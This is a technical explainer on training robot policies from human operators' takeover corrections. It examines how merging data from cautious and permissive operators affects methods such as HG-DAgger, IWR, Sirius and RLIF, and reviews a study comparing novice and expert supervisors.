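# Pooling Robot Correction Data from Operators with Different Intervention Styles

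## How robots learn from takeovers, and what an operator's style is

Many robots now run on a policy, a learned function that maps what the robot observes, such as camera images and joint positions, to what it does next. Engineers usually train the first version on human examples, then let the robot work while a person, called the operator, watches and takes control when something goes wrong. The operator's recorded actions become new training data, and the next version should need less help.

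One operator can supervise one robot this way, but anything larger needs more people. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), for instance, describes a fleet of robots that share a policy and uses operators' takeovers across the fleet to help train it. Pooling means training one policy on the merged data of several operators, who aren't interchangeable. Some step in at the first wobble, while others wait to see whether the robot recovers on its own. They also correct the robot differently and return control at different moments, and all these differences end up in the data.

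### Behavior cloning and drift

The simplest way to train a policy starts from demonstrations. In a demonstration an operator performs the whole task by remote control, and the robot's own policy plays no part. The recording splits into pairs: a situation *s* and the action *a* that the operator took in it. Behavior cloning is ordinary supervised learning on those pairs. For continuous actions, such as arm movements, training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make the average squared gap between the policy's action and the operator's as small as possible:

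$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,\|\pi_\theta(s)-a\|^2$$

Here *D* is the set of recorded pairs and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy.

The policy never copies the operator perfectly, so it makes errors when it runs on its own. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives some of the reasons: the network may lack capacity, the demonstrations do not cover every variation of the task, and sensors are noisy. Each error moves the robot slightly off the path the operator would have followed. The training data are thinner there, so the next error is more likely and pushes the robot further out. The robot ends up in situations that no longer resemble the ones it trained on, which researchers call distribution shift or covariate shift.

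Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, it can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over a task of *T* steps. The number of steps is squared because an early mistake can spoil every step after it. For example, a 30-second task with 20 commands per second has 600 steps. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the policy would make an expected 0.06 errors per run if one error did not lead to others, but in the worst case it would make 36.

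Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects labels in the situations that the robot itself reaches. Training begins with ordinary demonstrations. The robot then runs its current policy, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action. The policy trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. With enough rounds, the extra cost grows roughly as $uT\varepsilon$, where ε is now the error rate in situations the robot actually visits, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, *u* stays small and the extra cost grows roughly with $T$ rather than $T^2$.

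The guarantee assumes that the labels come from one expert, modelled as a single function. Santana notes that DAgger normally treats this expert as deterministic, so each situation has exactly one reference action. Two people labelling the same robot may break this assumption by choosing different actions in the same situation.

### From labels to takeovers

DAgger requires a lot of human work. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that the 600 steps above mean 600 labels for every run, and for each one the person has to estimate a precise arm movement without making it. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) also object, in *HG-DAgger*, that people rely on feedback to steer. If a driver turns the wheel and the car doesn't respond, or responds only some of the time because control switches back and forth at random,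 the driver feels a lag and starts to overcorrect, which makes the labels worse.

HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) therefore gives the operator full control for an uninterrupted stretch. That stretch is a takeover, also called an intervention, and the actions the operator performs during it are the correction. A gating function *G(s)* equals 1 while the operator has control and 0 otherwise, so the behavior of the combined system is

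$$\pi(s) = G(s)\,\pi_H(s) + (1-G(s))\,\pi_R(s)$$

with $\pi_H$ for the human and $\pi_R$ for the robot's policy. Despite the plus sign nothing gets blended: at any moment exactly one of them acts. Kelly and colleagues define *G* through a "permitted set", meaning the situations that the operator considers safe. The operator takes over when the robot leaves that set and hands back once the robot is inside it again. Nobody writes the set down. It exists only in the operator's judgment, so two operators watching the same robot have two different *G*s.

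The method stores only the moments when *G(s)* = 1, each as the robot's sensor readings paired with the operator's action. The operator may have seen more than the sensors registered, so the reason for a takeover can be missing from the record. Moments when the robot acted without intervention are called non-intervention samples. HG-DAgger discards them, while Mandlekar and colleagues keep them. Some later loss functions also use the timing of takeovers as a training signal.

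In the driving experiments of Kelly and colleagues, a car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. All methods started from a policy cloned on 10,000 labelled moments, then went through five further rounds of about 2,000 labels each. On a real vehicle with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one of each, and plain behavior cloning had one collision and six road departures. Five obstacle layouts are too few to settle much, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge, though HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation. (It learns a safety threshold from the policy's uncertainty at the moments of takeover, too.)

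Much newer systems use the same loop. *DeMaVLA* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it almost unchanged to improve a 6.6-billion-parameter model that folds clothes with two arms. *Learning from Fleet Experience* adds rules for selecting training data. Its policy predicts about one second of movement at a time, and a stretch of recording that long counts as a training target only if a human controlled the robot throughout. The system also discards the first moments of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the controls. These rules affect operators differently. Someone who corrects with half-second nudges in the middle of a task contributes nothing to training, however good the nudges are.

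### When the robot asks for help

Human-gated collection requires someone to watch the robot constantly, which is tiring and scales badly when a few people supervise many robots. In robot-gated collection, the robot decides when to request a takeover.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) has the robot request help when a situation is novel or risky. A situation counts as novel when several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, propose conflicting actions. It counts as risky when a learned estimate of the chance of finishing the task drops too low. Control returns to the robot when its proposed action is close to the human's and the estimated risk has fallen below a second, stricter limit. The supervisor sets only a budget. With a budget of 10 percent, the robot requests help in situations that score above the 90th percentile for novelty or risk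 among those it has visited.

A rule like this applies one standard of timing to every operator, but it only partly solves the problem. The operator still chooses what to do during the takeover, and the robot can be poor at recognizing trouble. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a simulated drive in which an uncertainty-based rule failed to request help when a car suddenly turned across the road, but requested it on a curve the policy could already handle. The paper's method learns when to ask by imitating human takeovers. It starts from human-gated runs, so the habits of whoever supervised those runs probably shape it.

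### One takeover, three choices

A good running example is the simulated coffee machine task used by Mandlekar and colleagues, in which a robot arm has to pick up a coffee pod, insert it into a holder and close the lid. Insertion is the hard part, because a small deviation makes the pod collide with the rim. The operator watches a video stream in a web browser, holds down a button on a smartphone to take control, and moves the phone to move the arm.

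If the arm is coming down slightly off center, the operator has to decide when to take control and then what to do. They might take over while the pod is still well above the holder, or only once it has touched the rim. They might then lift the arm and line it up again, or slide the pod sideways into place.

Operators also differ in when they hand control back to the policy. One does so as soon as the pod hangs straight above the holder, while another finishes the insertion and closes the lid first. *AutoIntervene* (2026) notes that a manual hand-back depends on the operator's judgment and the timing of a button press, so a takeover can continue into situations the policy already handles. The second operator's data then contains a lot of unnecessary lid-closing.

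Some projects try to standardize these choices. *Res-HIL* (2026) has the operator take over when the robot's movement looks likely to cause failure, break something or make the task unrecoverable, and return control once the robot is in a state it can recover from. *RaC* (2025) requires every takeover to include a recovery and a correction, then ends the episode, so the operator never hands control back to the robot mid-episode. Written rules narrow the differences between operators, but people will still differ in what they judge "likely to cause failure."

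### Cautious and permissive operators

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) offers a simple model of that judgment. The operator keeps a running total of how badly the robot has behaved over a recent window of time and takes over when the total exceeds a threshold α. If the drifting pod adds 0.1 to the total at each step, an operator with α = 0.5 takes over on the sixth step and one with α = 2 on the twenty-first. At 20 steps per second, the second operator takes over three quarters of a second after the first, and the pod may have hit the rim by then.

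The takeover threshold is the level of perceived risk or lack of progress at which an operator takes control. A cautious operator has a low threshold and takes over early and often. A permissive operator has a high threshold and lets the robot continue longer. These labels don't explain why an operator takes over early or late. Zhu and colleagues saw late takeovers both when operators failed to react in time and when they noticed a mistake but waited to see whether the robot would recover. An operator's threshold can also change, because people may come to trust a policy as it improves.

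Real operators probably do not add up errors quite like this. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, for about 200,000 steps in all. The quality of the robot's latest action barely distinguished moments when people took over from moments when they didn't, but the robot's progress did distinguish them. People took over after stretches in which the robot had stopped getting closer to success or had slipped back. On this account, a cautious operator is one who takes over after only a short stall.

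The timing of a takeover determines what the correction can teach. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that veers off its path toward a tree. A last-moment takeover teaches the policy how to avoid hitting trees but not how to stay on the path. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on a real robot arm in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*. Their operators wore a headset that displayed the robot's planned motion, so they could take over before an error happened. Policies trained on those early corrections made roughly a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as policies trained on corrections made after errors. The headset changed what the operators could see, not their temperament, so this is evidence about early and late takeovers more than about cautious and permissive operators.

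Some operators control the robot much more than others. In *I3L* (2026), three people with different levels of experience supervised a robot hanging up mugs. In the first round, human control took up 16.1, 34.6 and 16.4 percent of the recordings. This share depends on both how readily an operator takes over and how long each takeover lasts. The second operator may have been more cautious, or may have been clumsier and needed more time to fix the same mistakes.

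### Timing, skill and preferred method

That ambiguity is a reason to keep three properties of an operator apart. With the coffee pod, they look like this:

- **Timing.** Two operators make the same smooth realignment, one while the pod is still in the air and the other after it has touched the rim.
- **Skill.** Two operators take over at the same instant. One seats the pod at the first attempt, and the other knocks it out of the gripper.
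- **Preferred method.** Two operators take over at the same instant and both succeed, but one brings the pod in from the left and the other from the right.

Teegavarapu and colleagues separate the first property from the rest by modelling a person as two functions, one for when to take over and one for how to act. The second function still mixes skill with preference, and their data show how hard the two are to separate. Participants' corrections scored worse than a reference policy trained for each task, which looks like a lack of skill. Yet people and the robot's final policy both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time while choosing different actions. The researchers attribute the different actions to different ways of solving the same task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A low score for a single action can therefore mean that the correction was bad or only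 that it was unfamiliar.

Takeover timing and skill are also separate traits. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) reports that novices took over significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who waited until the robot was closer to failure. Novices relied on plain cues, such as the robot stalling or coming close to an obstacle. So a cautious operator may be a beginner who takes over at every pause and then fumbles the insertion, or an expert who recognizes the drift and fixes it in half a second. Both have a low takeover threshold, but only the expert's corrections are worth copying.

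Suppose a cautious operator and a permissive one, equally skilled and with the same preferred method, each supervise the same robot as the pod begins to drift. The cautious operator's recording contains a correction at that moment, while the permissive operator's shows the robot carrying on, with a correction later from a worse position. Both operators did their job, and both recordings go into the same training set, so one policy is trained on two different responses to the same drift.

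## What merging cautious and permissive takeovers does to the training signal

The two responses to the drifting pod clash only if the training algorithm uses both. All the common methods use the operator's corrections, but they differ in how they treat the moments when the robot acted and nobody took over. HG-DAgger discards those moments. Some other methods imitate them, while others ignore the moments just before a takeover or penalize the robot for them. The harm from pooling the same two operators' data can therefore range from none to a lot, depending on the method.

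In an illustrative example, two equally skilled operators with the same preferred method each watch the same robot for 1,000 steps. The cautious operator takes over 40 times and the permissive operator 10 times, and every takeover lasts 10 steps. The cautious operator controls 400 steps and the permissive one 100, so the merged data contain 500 correction samples and 1,500 non-intervention samples.

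### Discarding the robot's actions

In each round, the HG-DAgger rule of Kelly and colleagues adds this set to the training data:

$$D_i=\{(o_t,\pi_H(s_t)) \,:\, G(s_t)=1\}$$

Here $o_t$ is the robot's sensor reading in situation $s_t$, and *G* and $\pi_H$ are the gating function and the operator's behavior, as before.

Under this rule, a cautious and a permissive operator can't contradict each other about the drifting pod, because the cautious operator adds a correction for that moment and the permissive operator adds nothing. Their styles still determine which situations the data cover and how densely. In the example, 80 percent of the corrections come from the cautious operator.

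The cautious corrections begin with the pod slightly off center and still in the air. None of them shows how to free a pod jammed against the rim, because the cautious operator always intervenes before that happens. Permissive corrections begin at the rim and rarely show how to stop a small drift. They may include some slightly misaligned positions as the operator lifts the pod and realigns it, but the policy needs to learn how to correct these positions while lowering the pod.

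Merging the two sets fills both gaps, so mixing styles can help more under HG-DAgger than under the other rules. The gaps probably aren't equally harmful, though. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger policies for a simulated humanoid on three datasets of equal size, which differed in how late the takeovers came. They used an expert policy in place of the human, because people can't steer a humanoid well enough. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones, and runs ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones. Since the datasets were the same size, the late corrections were less useful on average, not just scarcer.

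This makes sense because a policy that has learned to stop a drift early seldom needs to know what to do at the rim. It does need that knowledge if someone bumps the table, so adding a few deep recoveries to many early corrections could be worthwhile.

When the operator hands back control also affects coverage, since a late hand-back dilutes the corrections. On *AutoIntervene*'s seven-task benchmark, automatic switching led to higher average success than manual switching. With HG-DAgger, an operator who always finishes the task by hand can easily supply most of the training data but very little of the useful data.

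*Learning from Fleet Experience* still applies the discard rule, across 96 robots, and its system also stores only successful runs. That second condition loses more data from permissive operators, because when a late rescue fails, the system drops the whole run, including whatever the operator did right.

### A safety threshold that depends on who worked last

HG-DAgger does use the timing of takeovers in one place. Its policy is an ensemble of neural networks and, as in ThriftyDAgger, disagreement among them is a sign of uncertainty. Kelly and colleagues call this uncertainty "doubt" and define it as

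$$d(o_t)=\|\mathrm{diag}(C_t)\|_2$$

where $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' outputs, so that its diagonal contains the variance of each output. Whenever an operator takes over, the system logs the doubt at that moment. After training, it computes a safety threshold τ from the log *I*, which has *N* entries:

$$\tau=\frac{1}{N/4}\sum_{i=\lfloor 0.75N\rfloor}^{N} I[i]$$

The threshold τ is the mean of the last quarter of the log. Situations with doubt no higher than τ form the estimated permitted set, where the policy is supposed to be safe.

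In simulated driving, policies that started inside the estimated set had about a twelfth as many collisions per meter, and a twentieth as many road departures, as those that started outside it. Raising the threshold τ by a fairly small factor classed dangerous areas as safe, and lowering it classed safe areas as dangerous. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a deployed robot could use τ to decide when to switch to a more conservative controller, so an error in τ could be dangerous.

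Suppose the cautious operator's 40 takeovers all happen when the robot's doubt is 0.2. The permissive operator's 10 happen at 0.6, because by then the robot is further from anything in its training data. The mean of all 50 is 0.28, which matches neither operator's standard and is closer to 0.2 than to 0.6 only because the cautious operator took over more often.

The actual formula averages only the last 12 or so entries. If the cautious operator worked the final shift, τ is 0.2. If the permissive operator did, the last 12 entries consist of ten at 0.6 and two at 0.2, and τ is about 0.53. The order of the shifts alone changes the threshold by a factor of more than two and a half.

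Kelly and colleagues used the last quarter of takeovers because the policy by then closely resembles the finished one. That choice is sensible for a single operator. Computing τ separately for each operator would be safer when there are several, but someone would then have to choose either 0.2 or 0.6.

### Imitating the robot's actions

Mandlekar and colleagues object to throwing the robot's actions away. A policy retrained without them can change its behavior a lot, and then it makes new mistakes in new places. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), imitates the operator and the robot together. It trains on the distribution

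$$q(s,a)\propto \alpha\,\rho_I(s,a)+\rho_R(s,a),\qquad \alpha=\frac{|D_R|}{|D_I|}$$

where $\rho_I$ and $\rho_R$ describe how often each situation and action occurs among the corrections and among the non-intervention samples, and $|D_I|$ and $|D_R|$ are the sizes of the two sets. In practice, half of every training batch consists of corrections and half of robot actions. Each correction has weight α and each robot action has weight 1.

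With one operator, this balance clearly helped. On a task of threading a rod through a ring, IWR policies succeeded 87.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.7 percent for the same method without the balance and 75.3 percent for HG-DAgger. IWR also reached 87.3 percent when trained on the data collected with HG-DAgger's policies, so better data can't explain the gap. (It also beat HG-DAgger when three operators supervised the coffee task.)

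For the two operators of the example, the pooled balance is α = 1500/500 = 3. An engineer could also balance each operator's data separately, which gives 600/400 = 1.5 for the cautious operator and 900/100 = 9 for the permissive one. Both look like neutral choices, but they favor opposite people:

| | Cautious operator | Permissive operator |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 400 | 100 |
| Non-intervention samples | 600 | 900 |
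| Total weight, pooled balance | 1,800 (60%) | 1,200 (40%) |
| Total weight, separate balance | 1,200 (40%) | 1,800 (60%) |

Balancing the pooled data gives more weight to operators who take over more. Balancing each operator's data separately gives each operator a total weight of twice their number of non-intervention samples, so operators who take over less get more weight, and each permissive correction counts six times as much as a cautious one. The extra weight might be reasonable if permissive takeovers mark the parts of the task that matter, but it would be a bad idea if the operator is permissive because of inattention.

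IWR relies on the assumption that takeovers mark the hard parts of a task. Mandlekar and colleagues expect people to take over when the robot has trouble entering a "bottleneck", such as inserting the pod, and to hand back control once it is through. An operator who controls 40 percent of all steps is probably also taking over in easy parts, so IWR gives those parts extra weight too.

The derivation of the method also has a single person in it. Mandlekar and colleagues start from the objective

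$$J(\theta,q)=\mathbb{E}_{q(\tau)}\left[\log R(\tau)+\log p_{\pi_\theta}(\tau)-\log q(\tau)\right]$$

where τ is now a whole recorded run, $R(\tau)$ is how well it went and $p_{\pi_\theta}(\tau)$ is how likely the current policy is to produce it. The operator improves *q*, the distribution of recorded runs, by taking over where that raises success, while the policy's actions elsewhere keep *q* close to the policy. Training then fits the policy to *q*, and the two steps alternate. Two operators with different thresholds produce two different versions of *q*. Pooling fits the policy to a mixture of them that neither operator would have chosen.

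### When an average is worse than either action

Take a situation that comes up equally often on both shifts, and in which only the cautious operator takes over. The pooled data contain a human action $a_H$ with weight 3 and a robot action $a_R$ with weight 1, in equal numbers. A policy that outputs a single action and trains on squared error will settle on

$$\arg\min_a\left[3(a-a_H)^2+(a-a_R)^2\right]=0.75\,a_H+0.25\,a_R$$

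The mixture is 0.6 and 0.4 with separate balances, and 0.5 and 0.5 with no balance. HG-DAgger would learn only $a_H$.

Such an average is harmless as long as every action between the two would also be acceptable. Suppose the pod is drifting right, and the operator moves it 4 mm left while the robot lets it slide another 1 mm right. The average moves it 2.75 mm left. This correction is too weak but in the right direction, and the policy can correct again at the next step. A weak correction becomes a problem when the robot has only one chance before the pod hits the rim.

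When the two actions are separate solutions, an average can be worse than both. Suppose a post 6 cm wide stands in the arm's path. The robot is about to pass 4 cm to the left of the post's center, and the operator takes over and passes 4 cm to the right. Both routes clear the post, but the weighted average passes 2 cm to the right of center and hits it.

This can happen with real operators. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that supervisors can't see the whole policy, so they may correct the robot toward a different strategy from the one it was following. Treating those corrections as strict targets can then leave the policy with several incompatible actions for the same situation. The conflict comes from a difference in preferred method rather than in takeover timing, but earlier takeovers make it worse because the operator has had less chance to see which route the robot was taking.

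Many current policies output a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, so they can represent the two actions separately. In the example, such a policy would choose the human's action about three quarters of the time and the robot's about one quarter of the time. This is fine for the post, provided the policy sticks to the route it has picked. With the drifting pod, the robot still makes the old mistake, but less often.

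Apart from the averaging problem, IWR also teaches the policy to keep drifting until it reaches the point where the permissive operator usually took over, and then to recover. After the cautious operator takes over, that recording contains no further drift, while the permissive operator's recording shows the pod moving further off center. The robot's own actions are therefore the only training targets available in those later situations.

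*DUO Policy* (2026) still uses equal-sized batches. Its robot switches between a policy learned from recordings of human hands and one trained on robot data, and the robot-data policy trains on corrections and non-intervention samples in a 1:1 ratio. Imitating the robot's own actions should do little harm here, because the robot-data policy runs only when a learned gate detects a situation that requires precision, and its targets in those situations are corrections. But the gate also learns from the takeovers. If one operator takes over in a situation and another doesn't, the gate gets conflicting labels and may fail to switch where the robot needs help.

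### Ignoring the moments before a takeover

When an operator takes over, the robot was probably already doing something wrong. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, therefore stop imitating the robot's last actions before each takeover. Their system, Sirius, sorts every sample into one of four classes: demonstrations, corrections, ordinary robot actions and "pre-intervention" robot actions. A sample of class *c* has the weight

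$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's actual share of the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share it is supposed to have. Corrections get a share of one half, as in IWR. Pre-intervention actions get zero. Demonstrations keep their true share, and ordinary robot actions make up the rest. The weight multiplies the log-likelihood of each recorded action during training.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of this scheme on two simulated tasks. Success was highest when the share of corrections was one half, and fell when it was larger or smaller. Success also fell when they treated pre-intervention actions as ordinary ones.

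The pre-intervention class covers the 15 steps before each takeover. Liu and colleagues chose that length because their operator took about two seconds to react, so it can be quite wrong for another operator. They had only one person supervise each task and acknowledge that this person's skill and tolerance for risk may have biased the results.

If we leave out the demonstrations and assume evenly spaced takeovers, the cautious operator's takeovers in the two-operator example are 15 robot steps apart. All 600 of that operator's non-intervention samples therefore fall inside the window before a takeover and get zero weight, while the permissive operator loses only 150 of 900. Every robot action that Sirius still imitates comes from the permissive operator's shift, including some that the cautious operator would have stopped.

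The window removes the conflict over the drifting pod only if it is at least as long as the gap between the operators' takeovers. With the thresholds from the earlier example, the cautious operator takes over at step 6 and the permissive operator at step 21. A 15-step window before step 21 starts at step 6, so it removes all the robot actions that the cautious operator would have overridden. If the permissive operator waits until step 31, the window starts at step 16, and the policy still imitates the ten steps of drift before it.

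A longer window isn't an easy fix. In a related method that learns a cost for each situation, Zhu and colleagues marked all 30 steps before a takeover as bad, and performance was poor. They suspect that the window contained both good and bad actions. Even one person's delay varies a lot. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators marked takeover points on the same failure videos five times each, and 13 percent of one operator's marks differed by more than 3.3 seconds, well beyond the two seconds that Sirius allows for.

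Liu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which runs to delete to save memory, and found that deleting those with the fewest takeovers worked best. This rule keeps the difficult runs when there is only one operator, but when a cautious and a permissive operator's runs are pooled, it mostly keeps the cautious operator's, whether or not they were difficult.

*DexHiL* (2026), which trains a robot with a dexterous hand, has the opposite bias. In each trial with takeovers, it keeps only the data from the last takeover onward. Suppose the 1,000 steps in the example form ten trials of 100 steps, and the cautious operator takes over four times per trial and the permissive operator once. The cautious operator then loses three quarters of their correction steps and the permissive operator loses none, which leaves each with 100.

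### Penalizing the moments before a takeover

In Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, the takeover itself becomes the training signal. Their method uses reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is

$$r(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if an operator takes over at step } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

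The policy therefore learns to avoid takeovers. Corrections still enter the data, but the policy doesn't have to copy them, so an operator who steers the robot clumsily can still supervise it well if they have good judgment about when to take over.

Luo and colleagues model that judgment with a threshold δ. The operator takes over with a high probability β, such as 0.95, when

$$Q^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,\pi_{\mathrm{exp}}(s))>Q^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta$$

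and with probability 1 − β otherwise. $Q^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the operator's estimate of how well things will go after an action, $\pi_{\mathrm{exp}}(s)$ is what the operator would do and $\pi(s)$ is what the robot does. A cautious operator has a small δ and objects to slightly inferior actions. Under this model, the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one is at most

$$\min\{V^*-V^{\mathrm{ref}},\,V^*-V^{\mathrm{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

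Each *V* is a policy's expected total reward. $V^*$ is for the best policy, $V^{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the policy behind the operator's judgment, and $V^{\mathrm{exp}}$ for the operator's own behavior. Here ε is the rate at which the learned policy departs from the operator's choices, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 100δε, so doubling the operator's threshold δ doubles the allowance for error.

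The bound seems to favor cautious operators, but only if their judgment is sound. In simulated walking with a very weak expert, which scored about 20 percent of the reference level, RLIF scored 103 when takeovers followed the rule above and 19 when they were random. When Luo and colleagues kept the rule but made $Q^{\mathrm{ref}}$ less accurate, the score fell to 67 and then to 34. A nervous beginner who takes over at every pause may look like an operator with a small δ but be closer to the random case.

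The effect of pooling the two styles in RLIF depends on whether the drift would really have ended badly. If the permissive operator also takes over, 15 steps after the cautious one would have, the penalty still carries back to the original mistake. At γ = 0.99, discounting multiplies it by 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86. Counting only the next takeover, the mistake has a value of −1 in the cautious operator's data and about −0.86 in the permissive operator's, so the two signals differ little.

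If the robot would have recovered on its own, the permissive operator never takes over and the value on that shift is 0. The pooled estimate is then about −0.5, which is wrong for both shifts. More generally, Zhang and colleagues explain that the same action can lead to many sequences of takeovers, each with its own total reward, and that an ordinary value estimate keeps only the average. Their method learns the whole distribution of totals and, while collecting data, picks the action whose bad outcomes are least bad. It reached 94 percent success on a simulated box-arranging task, well ahead of RLIF. With pooled operators, it would probably behave as if the cautious one were always watching. The robot would be safe but would avoid recoveries it could have managed.

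Permissive supervision causes a different problem when there is little cautious data to go with it. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, analyze what a policy can learn from avoiding takeovers alone. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the probability of a takeover after action *a* in situation *s*, and let *d* describe how often a policy ends up in each combination of the two. The policy tries to minimize

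$$\mathcal{I}(d)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}[\phi(s,a)]$$

If the operator takes over at every departure from the best policy, only that policy avoids takeovers, but if the operator only prevents one disaster, a huge number of policies avoid them, many of them useless. In one experiment, the supervisor stopped a simulated lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground and never landed.

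By the same reasoning, a policy that neither of two operators interrupts has to satisfy both, so in the ideal case the cautious operator sets the standard and adding permissive data doesn't loosen it. This requires a policy that can satisfy both operators and still do the task. If one operator takes over whenever the arm approaches the coffee machine from the left, and the other whenever it approaches from the right, the policy least likely to trigger a takeover is to hover in front of the machine and do nothing.

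Pronovost and colleagues reduce the risk of idle policies by penalizing distance from the robot's initial policy. Training then favors ways of avoiding a takeover that resemble what the robot already did. The penalty helped most when takeovers were rare or not very informative, which is the kind of supervision a permissive operator provides.

### Comparing moments across thresholds

Much of this trouble comes from treating the absence of a takeover as the same evidence whoever was watching. For a cautious operator it means that the robot was doing well. For a permissive operator it may only mean that the robot hadn't crashed yet. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), an earlier method that Zhu and colleagues used for comparison, treats situations without a takeover as good ones. With delayed human takeovers in simulated highway traffic, EIL policies crashed or left the road in every run, while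 HG-DAgger policies did so in 85 percent. (On a roundabout and at an intersection, EIL did slightly better than HG-DAgger on this measure, so the assumption isn't always disastrous.)

Zhu and colleagues propose a rule that takes the threshold into account. Their method learns how costly each stretch of driving is by comparing pairs of recorded stretches. It concludes that stretch *i* was worse than stretch *j* only if an operator took over at the end of *i*, nobody took over at the end of *j*, and

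$$\alpha_i\ge\alpha_j$$

where α is the takeover threshold in force at the time. Suppose a permissive operator with α = 2 takes over in one stretch, and a cautious operator with α = 0.5 lets another one pass. The cost was above 2 in the first case and at most 0.5 in the second, so the comparison is valid. If instead the cautious operator takes over and the permissive operator doesn't, the costs are above 0.5 and at most 2, and either stretch could be the worse one. The method draws no conclusion from such a pair.

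On the highway task, this rule cut the rate of crashes and road departures to 34 percent. The rule depends on knowing the thresholds, which the operators reported afterwards on a four-point scale from "minor mistake" to "already crashed". When Zhu and colleagues replaced those reports with the threshold they had asked the operator to aim for, the rate rose to 58 percent. In their experiments, the threshold varied mainly over time, as the policy improved. Applying the rule to pooled data would also require two operators to agree on what counts as a minor mistake, and a cautious and a permissive operator may well disagree.

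## Studies of how operators differ in the timing and quality of takeovers

The rule of Zhu and colleagues can be applied only if the threshold behind every takeover is known, and the example with 40 takeovers against 10 rests on the assumption that one person was cautious and the other permissive. Real operators may not fall so clearly into these two types. Researchers have only begun to measure how operators differ, and they have mostly compared groups with different amounts of experience, not individuals.

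### Novices and experts watching the same robot

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and Monash University, offers the most direct comparison. In the study, 27 people supervised a tracked robot as it explored four simulated tunnels. The operator could help once per mission by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. This is a lighter takeover than steering an arm by hand, because the robot still does the driving.

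The researchers had recorded the robot's behavior in advance, so everyone watched the same run until they placed their waypoint, which ended the mission. Each run contained a planned failure. In three tunnels, the robot got stuck in a narrow passage, at a dead end, or near an obstacle on a slope. In the fourth, it went back down a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a short new one. The researchers measured timing relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck at the failure point for ten seconds.

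The 11 novices took over earliest and varied least in their timing. The 11 intermediate and 5 experienced operators waited until the robot was nearer the failure point. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds as a rule, because the robot sometimes frees itself in that time. One experienced participant waited before taking over but still suspected afterwards that waiting a little longer would have made the takeover unnecessary.

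The groups' takeover times overlap a lot, though. The paper's sums of squares imply that novices took over at most about 70 seconds earlier on average than everyone else, while times within the same group and tunnel had a standard deviation of about 110 seconds. If the times are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen novice takes over before a randomly chosen non-novice only about two times in three.

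Most participants put the waypoint close to the robot. Experienced operators placed theirs consistently and pointed the robot away from trouble. Novices and intermediates often got the direction wrong, and in one mission they sent the robot into the narrow tunnel where it was going to get stuck.

The researchers measured the value of each waypoint by running the simulation forward and recording how much area the robot then covered. Experienced operators' takeovers led to the most coverage, followed closely by those of intermediate operators. Novices' takeovers were not significantly better than leaving the robot alone, and some were worse. In the mission with the ignored tunnel, the robot covered more ground alone than with human help. Its mistake came near the end and only a few participants noticed it, so most takeovers there probably interrupted a robot that was doing fine.

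These results don't separate timing from skill as well as they seem to. If people place waypoints near the robot, and novices take over when it is in a different place, novices' waypoints will differ from other operators' even if both groups are equally good at placing them. The robot also ran into smaller delays before the planned failure, and because only one takeover was allowed, a novice who reacted to a delay had none left for the failure itself.

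Operators' confidence did not match their skill. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their takeovers at 7.0 on average, experienced operators at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 participants gave usable ratings. Weighting correction data by operators' ratings of their own ability could therefore give the most weight to data from novices.

### Treating 108 takeovers as 108 people

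The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Each of the 27 people supervised four missions, which makes 108 takeovers. An analysis of variance compares the differences between groups with the leftover variation, for which the paper lists 96 degrees of freedom. This is 108 minus the 12 combinations of four tunnels and three groups, so the analysis treats all 108 takeovers as independent. They probably aren't, since someone who takes over early in one tunnel may well do so in the next. Each person stays in one experience group for all four missions, so the analysis should compare the differences between groups with how much people in the same group differ from each other, which has only 27 − 3 = 24 degrees of freedom.

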